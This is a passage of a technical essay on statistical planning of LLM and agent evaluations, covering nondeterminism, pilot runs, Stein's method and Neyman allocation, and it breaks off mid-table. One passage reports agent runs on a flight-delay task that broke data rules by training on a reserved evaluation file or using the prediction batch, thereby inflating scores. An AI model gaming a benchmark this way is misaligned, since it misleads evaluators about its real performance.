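If a system is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, one run is enough to measure its performance on a task. Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to 0 to make a system deterministic, but its outputs usually still vary because of how servers run the models.

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers group requests from many users into batches to save time, and on most systems the batch size affects the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing outputs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny changes can swap the two most probable tokens when their scores are nearly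 equal.

A model can easily give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt produced the same output alone and in three kinds of batch, but in a batch of eight the output differed from token 58 onwards. An evaluator who tried only the other batches would have concluded that the system was deterministic.

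Caching, like batching, can make results vary between runs. Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when the same opening comes up again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that this can change the order of the calculations, even for requests sent one at a time. It also cites a study where changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. This matters when comparing versions, because repeats on one server would not reveal such a shift.

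Repeated runs of an agent tend to diverge later at temperature 0, but they still diverge. When Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 at the recommended temperature to 56 at temperature 0. Benchmark scores did not become steadier. Across six pairings of a model with an agent program, the standard deviation between sweeps was the same at temperature 0 in two and higher in four. Ten sweeps per setting are too few to establish that temperature 0 adds noise, but there is no sign that it reduces noise. Safety failures can also persist at temperature 0. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model tested 100 times on each prompt still failed in about 5.5% of runs at that setting.

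Evaluators cannot set temperature to 0 on several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, and reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature.

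Evaluators who run a model on their own servers can stop batch size from affecting its outputs. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations to do this, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed sizes instead. In its test, 32 prompts for each of three models gave identical results alone and in a batch of 32. But those outputs were at most eight tokens long, and the splits described above came at tokens 58 and 103. The method's design is a better reason to trust it than this test, because padding keeps the shape of each calculation the same whatever other requests arrive.

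The *CoRun* test used a temperature of 0.6 and a fixed *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, while deterministic calculations control the numerical differences. With both in place, a system will give the same result on every repeat, even if it passes half the time across seeds. Ten such runs provide only one observation, and their zero variance can't be used to estimate the pass rate for users with other seeds. To measure that rate, the evaluator has to change the seed on every run.

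A system that is deterministic in actual use can still fail rarely, but whether it fails depends entirely on the input. Repeating an input it has already handled correctly gives no new information, so an evaluator who wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs 299 different inputs that are a fair sample of those the system will receive. For an agent, the input includes its surroundings, so a slow web page or new search results can change the outcome even if the model's calculations are repeatable.

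### Questions and savings

| Question | What drives the number of runs | Does stability save runs? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average score, to within ±h? | Variance divided by h² | Yes, in proportion to the variance |
| Has the score changed by δ? | Both versions' variances, divided by δ² | Yes, if both versions are stable and δ stays the same |
| Is the failure rate below q? | About 3/q clean runs | No |
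| What is a rare failure rate, to within a fraction of itself? | The number of failures seen | No, rarer failures take more runs |
| Does the pass rate clear a threshold? | Variance and the squared distance from the threshold | Partly, and little when the distance is small |
| How does a deterministic system do on one fixed input? | Nothing varies | Yes, one run is enough |

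## Setting the total from a pilot batch

An evaluator who sets the total from a pilot batch follows six steps:

1. Choose the half-width, h, and the confidence level.
2. Make m pilot runs.
3. Estimate the variance, s², by adding up the squared distances of the scores from their mean and dividing by m − 1.
4. Use s² to calculate the total number of runs, N.
5. Make the remaining N − m runs.
6. Report the mean of all N scores with its interval.

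The pilot runs count towards the total, so the evaluator wastes runs only if the pilot is larger than the total required. In step 4, if the evaluator puts s² in place of σ² in n = z²σ²/h², a pilot whose scores happen to vary little leads to too few runs and too narrow an interval. In 1945 the statistician Charles Stein published a method that allows for this when scores follow a normal distribution.

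### Stein's two-stage method

Stein replaced z with t, a larger multiplier from Student's distribution, which describes the error of a mean when the standard deviation is itself an estimate. The size of t depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the variance estimate. A pilot of m runs has m − 1 of them. Albers (1992), in *Asymptotic Expansions for Two-Stage Rank Tests*, gives Stein's rule as

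N = max(m, ⌊s²/c⌋ + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For an interval of half-width h, the evaluator sets c = (h/t)².

Suppose a test has scores from 0 to 100, the pilot's standard deviation is 4, and the evaluator wants ±2 points at 95% confidence. For a pilot of ten runs, t is 2.262, so c is 0.782 and s²/c is 20.5, which gives a total of 21 runs. For a pilot of five, t is 2.776 and the total is 31. An evaluator who knew in advance that the true standard deviation was 4 would need 16 runs, and one who used Hoeffding's inequality would need 4,612.

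The method works because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent, so the pilot variance that determines N carries no information about whether the pilot mean was too high or too low. Whatever N turns out to be, the mean of all N runs is therefore normally distributed around the true mean with variance σ²/N. Stein showed that the error of this mean, divided by s/√N with s taken from the pilot alone, follows Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom exactly, so this ratio lies between −t and t 95% of the time. The rule makes N large enough that ts/√N never exceeds h, so the mean ±h contains the true mean at least 95% of the time, however large σ is.

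Chapman (1950), in *Some Two Sample Tests*, extends a result of George Dantzig's to show that no useful test that fixes the number of runs in advance has power independent of the unknown variances. Chapman also notes that two batches are simpler to manage than checking after every observation, though they may be less efficient.

To be exact, the final interval has to use the pilot's s, and the t that goes with it, however many runs follow. This makes the total larger than the known-variance figure by a factor of about t²/z², which is 1.33 for a pilot of ten and 2.0 for a pilot of five. The method can also give odd results. If the 11 runs after a pilot of ten were plainly more scattered than the pilot, the interval would still be ±2. The 95% is an average over all possible pilots, including the misleading ones.

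### Graded scores and pass/fail scores

The saving in this example is so large because the worst-case standard deviation on a 0–100 scale is 50. The actual standard deviation of 4 is 12.5 times smaller, so the variance is about 156 times smaller. Even the normal formula needs 2,401 runs in the worst case.

Converting the same scores to pass/fail could eliminate the whole saving. With a pass mark near the average, about half the runs would pass, and measuring the pass rate to within ±2 points would take the full 2,401 runs. This is a good reason to keep a meaningful graded score. But grading helps only if scores often fall between 0 and 100, because partial credit that nearly always comes out as one or the other has almost the same variance as pass/fail.

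Stein's rule also suits pass/fail scores badly. For ±5 points at 95% confidence, a pilot of ten runs gives these totals:

| Passes in ten pilot runs | s² | Total by Stein's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 | 569 |
| 8 | 0.178 | 364 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 205 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first total is larger than the 385 runs given by the worst-case formula, and the second is barely smaller. The last is far too small. A system with a pass rate of 95% passes all ten pilot runs 60% of the time, and the evaluator would then stop with an interval of zero width. The proof of exactness also fails, because it requires the mean and variance to be independent, and the mean of pass/fail scores determines their variance.

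Graded scores can also be far from normal. *Kurtosis* measures how much of a distribution's variance comes from rare extreme values. It is 3 for a normal distribution and about 98 for a system that fails 1% of the time. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) describes a two-stage method for such data. The method multiplies the pilot variance by a safety factor, then calculates the size of the second batch with a formula that allows for departures from normality. Its guarantee depends on the evaluator assuming an upper limit for the kurtosis, which is hardest to defend for tasks with rare, severe failures.

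### How large the pilot should be

A small pilot makes t large, and a large one may exceed the total that the evaluator needed. In the example with s = 4 and a half-width of 2, the totals are:

| Pilot runs | t | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 75 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 21 |
| 15 | 2.14 | 19 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 20 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 30 |

Fifteen is best here, but the evaluator could know that only after estimating s. Trial designers often make the pilot about half of the originally planned sample. *Internal Pilot Studies*, an annotated bibliography by Szabo, Wang and colleagues (2012), describes simulations by Birkett and Day in which pilots with about 20 degrees of freedom gave error rates similar to those of larger pilots. By that guide, a pilot needs 21 runs of one system, or 11 runs of each of two versions.

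A larger pilot also makes the total more predictable. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* reports that, in simulations of medical tests with yes/no results, increasing the interim sample hardly changed the average total but greatly reduced the error in individual studies' totals. Skewed scores need particular caution. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Confidence Interval for the Gini Index* (2026) reports that, in simulations with skewed distributions, a considerable share of two-stage intervals were wider than planned, though this share fell as the pilot grew.

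The pilot should be larger when the evaluator wants more precision. Halving the half-width in the example to 1 point raises the number of runs needed with known variance to 62. A pilot of 10 runs then leads to a total of 82, and a pilot of 30 leads to 67. *High-Confident Nonparametric Fixed-Width Uncertainty Intervals* (2019) discusses rules that increase the pilot as the half-width shrinks. Under one of them, halving the half-width doubles the pilot and roughly quadruples the total, so the pilot becomes a smaller share of the runs.

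Two sweeps of a whole benchmark can be enough of a pilot if the evaluator compares them task by task. Suppose two sweeps of 500 pass/fail tasks disagree on 100 tasks. The within-task variance is then about 0.1, and the standard deviation of a sweep's score is √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points. Measuring the score on these tasks to within ±1 point takes eight sweeps. An evaluator who used only each sweep's overall score would need 16 sweeps after a pilot of five with the same standard deviation, and 323 after a pilot of two. The task-level estimate is much more precise because it draws on 500 comparisons, but it would miss a fault that shifted one entire sweep.

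### Minimum and maximum totals

PANDA's *Sample Size Re-estimation (SSR)*, guidance on adaptive clinical trials from the University of Sheffield, distinguishes *restricted* from *unrestricted* designs. Both allow the new total to be higher than the original, but only an unrestricted design allows it to be lower. An evaluator who set the original total with the worst-case formula needs an unrestricted design, because a restricted one could never reduce the number of runs.

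A minimum total protects against a pilot that underestimates the variance, and it can also improve the final interval. An evaluator who commits in advance to at least 20 runs can set the total from a pilot of ten, then use the variance of the first 20 runs in the final interval. For normally distributed scores the coverage remains exact, because those 20 runs always happen and their mean is independent of their variance. The multiplier falls from 2.26 to 2.09, although the interval may be slightly wider or narrower than planned. Szabo and colleagues credit Proschan and Wittes with this improvement to Stein's method.

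For pass/fail scores and a half-width of 5 points, capping the total at 385 runs loses no precision, because 385 is already the worst-case total. For graded scores, the budget usually sets the cap, and an evaluator who reaches it will miss the intended precision and should report the wider interval. *Blinded and unblinded sample size reestimation in crossover trials balanced for period* makes the equivalent point that a trial that reaches its maximum size will probably be underpowered.

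### Variance from an earlier version

Evaluators often have plenty of runs of the previous version, and the variance of those runs is useful for choosing the pilot size and estimating the budget. Setting the total from that variance alone, without a pilot, is risky because the new version's variance may differ. For example, if the old version had a standard deviation of 4, an evaluator might plan 16 runs for a margin of ±2 points. If the new version's standard deviation is 6, those runs give a margin of only ±2.9.

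Underestimating the standard deviation also weakens comparisons. With a standard deviation of 4, detecting a 4-point difference with 80% power takes 16 runs per version. If the true standard deviation is 6 for both versions, those 16 runs give about 47% power. Denne and Jennison (1999) address this sensitivity to a wrong guess in *Estimating the sample size for a t-test using an internal pilot*. PANDA recommends re-estimating the sample size when the standard of care has changed since earlier studies. A new model or a rewritten agent program is a similar change, and a few new pilot runs reduce the risk of relying on an outdated estimate.

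### Error rates when pilot data count twice

Clinical researchers call a pilot whose data also enter the final analysis an *internal pilot*. If the evaluator sets the total from the pilot and then applies the ordinary formulas to all the data, as if the total had been fixed from the start, the final variance estimate is too low on average. This is because the evaluator adds few runs when the pilot variance happens to be low, so the low value keeps most of its weight, but adds many runs when it happens to be high, which reduces the weight of the high value.

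Coffey and Muller, in *Some Distributions and Their Implications for an Internal Pilot Study*, calculated the size of the effect for normal data. In a study with 20 planned observations and a pilot of ten, the final variance estimate could average as little as 89% of the true value, and the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test could reach 6.5%. In a larger study, with a pilot of 44 and at least 86 observations in total, both effects were negligible. A nominal 95% confidence interval may likewise cover the true value slightly less than 95% of the time.

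Denne and Jennison's test is a compromise between this shortcut and Stein's method. It compares two groups using the variance of all the data, but each observation after the pilot adds only one-eighth of a degree of freedom, according to Szabo and colleagues. With ten pilot runs of each version and 40 further runs in total, the test would use 18 + 5 = 23 degrees of freedom, instead of the ordinary 58. Denne and Jennison report that their procedure controlled false alarms and missed differences more closely than existing methods. The control was good even with pilots as small as five. They chose the one-eighth weight using simulations of t-tests, which don't justify the same weight for pass/fail scores.

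*How to Safely Reassess Variability and Adapt Sample Size?* provides software that calculates the largest possible rise in the false-alarm rate and a stricter significance level to offset it. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, describes an exact alternative, which tests the two batches separately and combines the results by a rule chosen beforehand. Jennison also notes that the false-alarm rate hardly rises if the analyst estimates the variance from both groups mixed together, without knowing which group each result came from. But Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment*, show that when the groups really differ, this *blinded* estimate biases the final estimate of the difference towards zero, sometimes substantially if the first batch is small.

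### Sharing runs among tasks

A pilot can also show where to spend the remaining runs. Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, task i has standard deviation σᵢ, and the evaluator runs it nᵢ times. For these fixed tasks,

variance of the score = (1/T²) × the sum of σᵢ²/nᵢ.

One more run of task i reduces its term by σᵢ²/[nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)]. The best allocation makes this reduction about equal for every task, since otherwise moving a run from one task to another would help, so nᵢ should be proportional to σᵢ. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. If runs of some tasks cost more than others, the same argument makes nᵢ proportional to σᵢ divided by the square root of the cost per run.

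Suppose an evaluation has a budget of 1,000 runs for 100 tasks, of which 80 have a pass rate of 98% and 20 have a pass rate of 50%. Running every task ten times gives a standard error of 0.81 percentage points for the mean pass rate. Neyman allocation lowers this to 0.67 points by giving six or seven runs to each task with a 98% pass rate and about 24 to each task with a 50% pass rate. Equal allocation would need about 1,460 runs to match that.

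Three pilot runs per task are not enough on their own for this calculation. A task with an 80% pass rate passes all three runs 51% of the time, and its measured standard deviation is then zero. Neyman allocation would give it no more runs, although its true standard deviation of 0.4 makes it one of the noisier tasks. The score can also become biased. If the evaluator stops after three runs when they all agree, and otherwise makes 17 more and averages all 20, the average score for this task is 88%. This is because three straight passes count as 100%, while 17 more runs bring mixed results close to 80%. For a task with a 20% pass rate, the average score is 12%.

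To measure how much this matters, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, collected 1,024 answers from each of six models to each of 1,418 questions. This gave them nearly exact pass rates, which they used to simulate evaluations with smaller budgets. Allocating runs with perfect knowledge of the pass rates would have cut the variance of a benchmark score by about 60% compared with equal allocation. Allocating them by each task's pilot variance cut it by only 5.7 to 8.5%, even with the best pilot size chosen in hindsight.

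### Pooling information across tasks

The remedy is to use the pilot results of all the tasks when estimating the variance of each one. Shen and colleagues assume that the pass rates of a benchmark's tasks come from a common distribution, and they estimate its centre and spread from the full pilot. They then use this distribution and each task's own results to calculate that task's expected variance. The expected variance is never zero, even for a task that passed every pilot run.

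Suppose two benchmarks each have an average pass rate of 50%. On the first, nearly every task is either very easy or very hard, and about 79% of three-run pilots are unanimous. On the second, most pass rates are near the middle, and about 32% are unanimous. With typical distributions of these two shapes, a task that passed all three runs has an expected variance of about 0.04 on the first benchmark and 0.22 on the second. Compared with a task that passed two out of three, it should get about half as many further runs on the first benchmark and almost the same number on the second.

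Shen and colleagues avoid the bias from lucky streaks by giving every task at least one new run after the pilot. They compute one benchmark average from the pilot runs and another from the later runs, and both are unbiased. They combine the two with a weight chosen before any results arrive, so the combined average is also unbiased.

The pooled method cut the variance by 12.8% with an average of eight runs per task, 19.9% with 16, and 33.6% with 64. Most of the improvement over the unpooled method comes from avoiding zeros. A simpler version that gave every task the same starting assumption, without learning from the other tasks, cut the variance by 10.4% at eight runs and 33.0% at 64. But Shen and colleagues tuned that version in hindsight, which an evaluator can't do. The pooled version needed no tuning. In one of the 107 combinations of model and benchmark, pooling did slightly worse than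 equal allocation.

In the timing tests, the method was not worth using at eight runs per task because machines stood idle while the last pilot answers finished. Even a version that started likely follow-up runs early took 11% longer than equal allocation, while adding runs to every task to get roughly the same precision took about 4% longer. At 16 runs per task, the early-start version was the faster of the two, taking 3% longer than equal allocation compared with 14% for adding runs. Agent evaluations often have only three to six runs per task, so equal allocation is probably the better default for them.

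Evaluators can also use information from groups of similar tasks or from another model. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) used Neyman allocation to decide how many of 50 test tasks to draw from each of 28 groups. It adjusted the pilot standard deviations towards a separate estimate of how much room each group had for improvement, and required at least one task per group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a weaker model in place of the model under test, and came close to the ideal allocation on its benchmarks. Both methods choose which tasks to include. A weaker model is less reliable for allocating repeated runs, because it may always fail a task that the stronger model passes half the time.

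An evaluator comparing two versions of a system has only two standard deviations to estimate and little to pool. Cai and Rafi (2022) studied this case in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, for experiments with a treatment and a control group. With normal outcomes and a total pilot size of 20, Neyman allocation did worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the true standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. For one strongly skewed distribution, the range was 0.49 to 2.22. Unequal allocation can at best halve the variance, while a misleading pilot can increase it without limit. Two versions of the same agent will often have similar standard deviations, and an equal split is safer when they do.

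## How a few early runs understate the variance

The variance estimated from five pilot runs is less than half the true variance about 26% of the time, even when the scores are normally distributed and the runs are independent. The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so an evaluator who relies on such an estimate makes fewer than half the runs needed. Pass/fail scoring, occasional extreme results and runs that share a server can all make the problem worse.

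### The sampling error of a variance estimate

The pilot variance, s², comes from the distances between m scores and their own mean. Those distances always add up to zero, so any m − 1 of them determine the last one. If the scores are normal with true variance σ², the sum of the squared distances, divided by σ², behaves like the sum of m − 1 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. Statisticians call the distribution of such a sum *chi-squared* with m − 1 degrees of freedom, so

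(m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

If run scores are independent and normally distributed, (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, where s² is the variance estimated from m runs and σ² is the true variance. The estimate is less than half the true variance when this value is below (m − 1)/2. For five runs, that threshold is 2, and the probability of falling below it is 1 − 2/e, or about 26%. The standard deviation of s² is √(2/(m − 1)) times σ².

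| Pilot runs | Standard deviation of s², relative to σ² | Chance that s² is below the truth | Chance that s² is below half the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 59% | 26% |
| 10 | 47% | 56% | 12% |
| 20 | 32% | 54% | 4% |
| 50 | 20% | 53% | 0.1% |

Any one pilot is more likely to underestimate the variance than overestimate it, because the chi-squared distribution is skewed. A few large overestimates balance the more frequent small underestimates, so s² still equals σ² when averaged over many pilots. The estimated standard deviation is too low even on average, by 6% with five runs and 3% with ten. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* reports the same pattern in 10,000 simulated clinical pilots of each size. The average bias became negligible above 50 participants, but individual estimates still varied considerably.

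Agent evaluations seldom run one task that many times. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn unfamiliar games, gives standard deviations for 31 agent configurations and warns that the small number of trials limits their precision. Measures of behavioural consistency are also imprecise when there are few runs. When Yagubyan split ten runs per task into halves, the tool-sequence consistency scores from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.66.

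Pooling the within-task variances of all the tasks, as Mustahsan and colleagues do, largely removes this problem for a benchmark score. With three runs of one task, the standard deviation of the variance estimate s² is as large as the true variance σ². With three runs of each of 100 tasks of similar variance, pooling gives 200 degrees of freedom and reduces that standard deviation to 10% of σ².

### Lost power and lost coverage

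Suppose an evaluator plans a comparison for 90% power with a one-sided 5% test. Under this plan, the true difference is 1.645 + 1.28, or 2.93, standard errors from zero. If the true variance is twice the pilot estimate, the standard error is √2 times as large as planned, so the difference is only 2.07 standard errors from zero and the test detects it about 66% of the time. An error in the other direction doesn't make up for this, because if the true variance is half the estimate, power rises only from 90% to 99%.

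Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, describe a trial of two diets whose planners assumed a standard deviation of 0.52 and observed 0.78. With the planned 60 patients per group, the power was 45% instead of 80%, and reaching 80% would have taken 142 per group. They cite two surveys of such errors. In one, the observed standard deviation exceeded the assumed one in 80% of trials. In the other, which covered only 21 standard deviations, the errors averaged zero but were large in both directions. When Tavernier and Giraudeau simulated trials with errors like those in the second survey, 23% of the trials planned for 80% power had less than 60%.

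A final test that re-estimates the variance from all the results keeps its false-alarm rate close to 5% in these cases. The evaluator gets a wider interval than planned and may miss a real difference, but the width shows that the plan included too few runs.

If an evaluator puts a low s² into the ordinary formula, stops too early and still reports the planned half-width, the interval will contain the true mean less often than it should. When s² is half the true variance, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean 83% of the time. If the total number of runs is well above the pilot size, coverage averaged over all pilots is 88% with a pilot of five runs, 92% with ten and 93% with 20. Stein's larger multiplier corrects this shortfall when scores are normally distributed.

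Checking after every run makes the shortfall worse, because the evaluator stops the first time the variance looks small enough. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the target is ±2, 16 runs are enough. An evaluator who applies the ordinary formula from the second run onwards would stop after two runs 28% of the time. Even a full ±2 around the mean of those two runs would contain the true mean only 52% of the time.

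*Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations* (2013) gives the same warning about simulations that stop when an interval becomes narrow enough. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) proves that a rule of this kind reaches its intended coverage as the target width shrinks towards zero. That result applies to very long tests, so it gives little assurance of coverage when the target requires only 16 runs.

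Testing may also stop too early when the target precision is relative to the mean, such as ±5% of the average score. Wu and Kawai (2025) note in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* that this can happen if the measured mean is too large compared with the measured variance. A lucky series of passes at the start of a test has this effect, since it raises the mean and lowers the variance.

### Pilots with no failures

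A system that fails 5% of its runs has an outcome variance of 0.0475, but a pilot of ten runs can only give an estimate of 0 or of at least 0.1. In the 60% of pilots with no failures, the estimate is zero, and by the formula no more runs are needed. If one run fails, s² is 0.1, more than twice the true variance, and the formula gives 154 runs for a target of ±5 points instead of the correct 73.

At a pass rate of p, all m runs give the same result with probability pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ. Yamin (2026) uses this formula in *When and How to Pilot* to show that a noisy group can easily look perfectly steady in a pass/fail pilot. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of no failures is 36% with 20 runs and 8% with 50.

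The safe alternative is to plan with the largest variance that the pilot hasn't ruled out. The evaluator first finds an exact 95% upper limit, q, on the failure rate, which after a clean pilot is the zero-failure bound. If q is below one half, q(1 − q) is an upper limit on the variance and replaces σ² in the formula. Otherwise the evaluator uses the worst case of 1/4. For ±5 points at 95% confidence, the totals, including the pilot runs, are:

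| Pilot runs | Upper limit on the failure rate after no failures | Total after no failures | Total after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 381 | 385 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 295 | 367 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 185 | 261 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 85 | 128 |

Five pilot runs without a failure reduce the worst-case total of 385 runs by only four, while 50 reduce it by 300. A system with a 5% failure rate will most often fail two or three times in a pilot of 50, which gives totals of 163 and 194 runs respectively. These are around half the worst-case total, but more than twice what an evaluator who knew the pass rate would need. The upper confidence limit on the failure rate will be too low in at most 5% of pilots, and the final interval may then be wider than ±5 points. The evaluator should therefore report the interval calculated from the results, not the planned one.

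The same calculation works for a system that nearly always fails if the evaluator counts passes instead of failures. Yamin's version counts whichever outcome is rarer, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose in advance. With two identical results, this version allows any variance from 0 to 1/4.

For partial-credit scores between 0 and 1, Yamin uses a more general limit. With 95% confidence, the true standard deviation is at most

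s + √(2 ln(20)/(m − 1)).

This holds for any distribution of independent scores on that scale, but it requires a large pilot. Even if all the scores are identical, the limit stays at or above the maximum standard deviation of 0.5 until the pilot has 25 runs. With 50 identical scores, the limit justifies a total of 188 runs for ±5 points, compared with 85 for pass/fail scores. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) derives tighter limits, including versions that remain valid when checked after every score.

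### Skewed and multi-peaked scores

The chi-squared calculation is too optimistic when a few extreme runs carry most of the variance. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* gives the general formula, in which κ is the kurtosis:

variance of s² = (σ⁴/m) × [κ − (m − 3)/(m − 1)].

For normal scores, the variance of s² reduces to the chi-squared result, 2σ⁴/(m − 1), where m is the number of runs. The scores of a system that fails 1% of the time have a kurtosis of about 98. With 20 runs of that system, the standard deviation of s² is 2.2σ², compared with 0.32σ² for normal scores. It would take about 920 runs to estimate its variance as precisely as 20 runs do for normal scores.

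A pilot can underestimate the variance in the same way when scores have more than one peak. Suppose an agent usually scores close to 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but one run in ten takes a wrong approach and scores 0.20. The true variance is 0.0273, and a target of ±0.05 requires 42 runs. In 35% of ten-run pilots, no run takes the wrong approach. The pilot variance is then around 0.0001, about 270 times too small, and the formula gives a sample size of one run.

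Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the programs from 312 runs on the flight-delay task by how often each ranked a late flight above an on-time one. Ten runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained on a labelled file reserved for evaluation and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. The ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Removing all ten lowered the best score to 0.7695 and the median standard deviation between identical runs from 0.0133 to 0.0107, a fall of about 35% in the variance. The spread between the six pairings' averages hardly changed.

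The effect was much larger in one pairing, the agent program Hermes with the model GLM-5.3 Flash. Five of its 52 runs broke the rules. The published averages imply a mean score of about 0.788 for those five and 0.738 for the other 47. Including the five makes the variance at least two and a half times as large. At that rate of rule-breaking, a pilot of five runs has a 60% chance of containing no such runs, and a pilot of ten has a 36% chance.

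Before estimating the variance, an evaluator therefore has to decide which runs count. An evaluator who checks every run and rejects those that break the rules can plan with the smaller figure. If every score enters the average, the evaluator needs the larger figure, which a small pilot will often understate.

The problem has no general solution for quantities without an upper limit, such as cost. Yamin gives the example of an outcome that is almost always the same but very occasionally far off. The rare value can make the variance arbitrarily large, and most pilots will miss it. A valid upper limit on the variance therefore requires an assumption about the extremes. Yamin's result shows that if the evaluator assumes a kurtosis of at most 98, a pilot of identical scores needs at least 76 runs before any method can give a finite 95% limit. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals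 Via Monte Carlo Sampling* presents a two-stage method with a full guarantee, but with its suggested settings the method needs a pilot of 59,311 runs to allow for a kurtosis of 10. That may be practical for a quick simulation, but not for an agent that costs several dollars a run.

If the scale has fixed ends, the evaluator can use a safeguard that needs fewer runs, based on the exact limit for pass/fail scores. If ten pilot runs all score close to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a very different result on any one run could still be as high as 25.9%. In the worst case, all of those different results would be zeros, which would make the variance about 0.108 and require 166 runs in total for ±0.05. After 50 similar pilot runs, the same calculation gives a total of 48, so the evaluator could stop.

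### Dependence and drift

All these calculations assume that pilot runs are independent and represent the later ones. Anything that the pilot runs share moves their scores together. It therefore disappears from the distances between each score and the pilot mean, but it remains in the error of the mean. If every two runs in a pilot have correlation ρ, then on average

s² = σ²(1 − ρ), while the variance of the mean = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m.

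With ten runs and a correlation of 0.2, s² averages 80% of the true variance. The variance of the mean is 2.8 times what it would be with ten independent runs, and 3.5 times what the evaluator would calculate from s². More runs of the same kind can't reduce the variance of the mean below ρσ².

In the extreme case, the evaluation software caches a model's replies and replays them when the same request recurs, so ten runs may be ten copies of one run. Partial caching is harder to spot. An agent might receive the same stored reply to its first request in every run and diverge only later, so the pilot would omit the variation caused by different first replies. The evaluator should turn off caching for repeated runs, or at least confirm from the logs that each reply was new.

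A pilot that runs on one server in one afternoon tends to understate the variance if the remaining runs will use other machines at busier times. Tavernier and Giraudeau warn of a similar problem in medicine, where a pilot in one hospital tends to understate the variation across several because patients at one centre are more alike. *Pitfalls in the design and analysis of paediatric clinical trials* describes a trial that assumed a standard deviation of two days for time on a ventilator, based on part of an earlier single-centre trial. Across several centres the standard deviation was 5.3 days, and the trial needed 196 patients per group instead of 30.

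The provider of a hosted model may also change it during the evaluation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the software build, load and routing can change at any time, and that their measurements include any such changes. If an update lowers a pass rate from 95% to 80%, the outcome variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.16, and the evaluation needs 246 runs instead of the planned 73. The average would also mix two systems, so the evaluator should start again with the new version. The limits from Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas don't cover this case either, since they require a constant mean and variance.

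The available checks for drift are reassuring, but they cover periods too short to show that a hosted model will stay the same for weeks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 156 runs with one model over two days, and the first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places. Nguyen ran an unchanged agent on a set of 48 tasks in three separate sessions, and it succeeded in 19, 21 and 20 of 96 runs.

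Spreading the pilot over several sessions and machines lets the evaluator measure these shared effects. If the session averages differ by more than the variation within sessions can explain, the evaluator should treat each session as one observation when calculating the error. Five sessions then provide only four degrees of freedom, however many runs each contains.

The variance may also change with the test data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the median standard deviation between runs fell from 0.0107 to 0.0060. An evaluator relying on a pilot with the first set of flights would have planned about three times as many runs as the second set needed. Evaluators who change the scoring data should therefore estimate the variance again, even if the agent is the same.

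### Comparing the remedies

A larger pilot is the simplest remedy, but halving the relative error of s² takes about four times as many runs. Another option is to keep the pilot small and plan with an upper confidence limit on the variance. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, give the limit as

s² × (m − 1)/χ²,

where χ² is a low percentile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The 20th percentile gives an 80% limit, which is at least as large as the true variance in 80% of pilots. The statistician Richard Browne recommended that level, while others have used 95%. For a pilot standard deviation of 4 and a target of ±2, the totals are:

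| Pilot runs | Total with no allowance | Stein's method | 80% limit: multiplier and total | 95% limit: multiplier and total |
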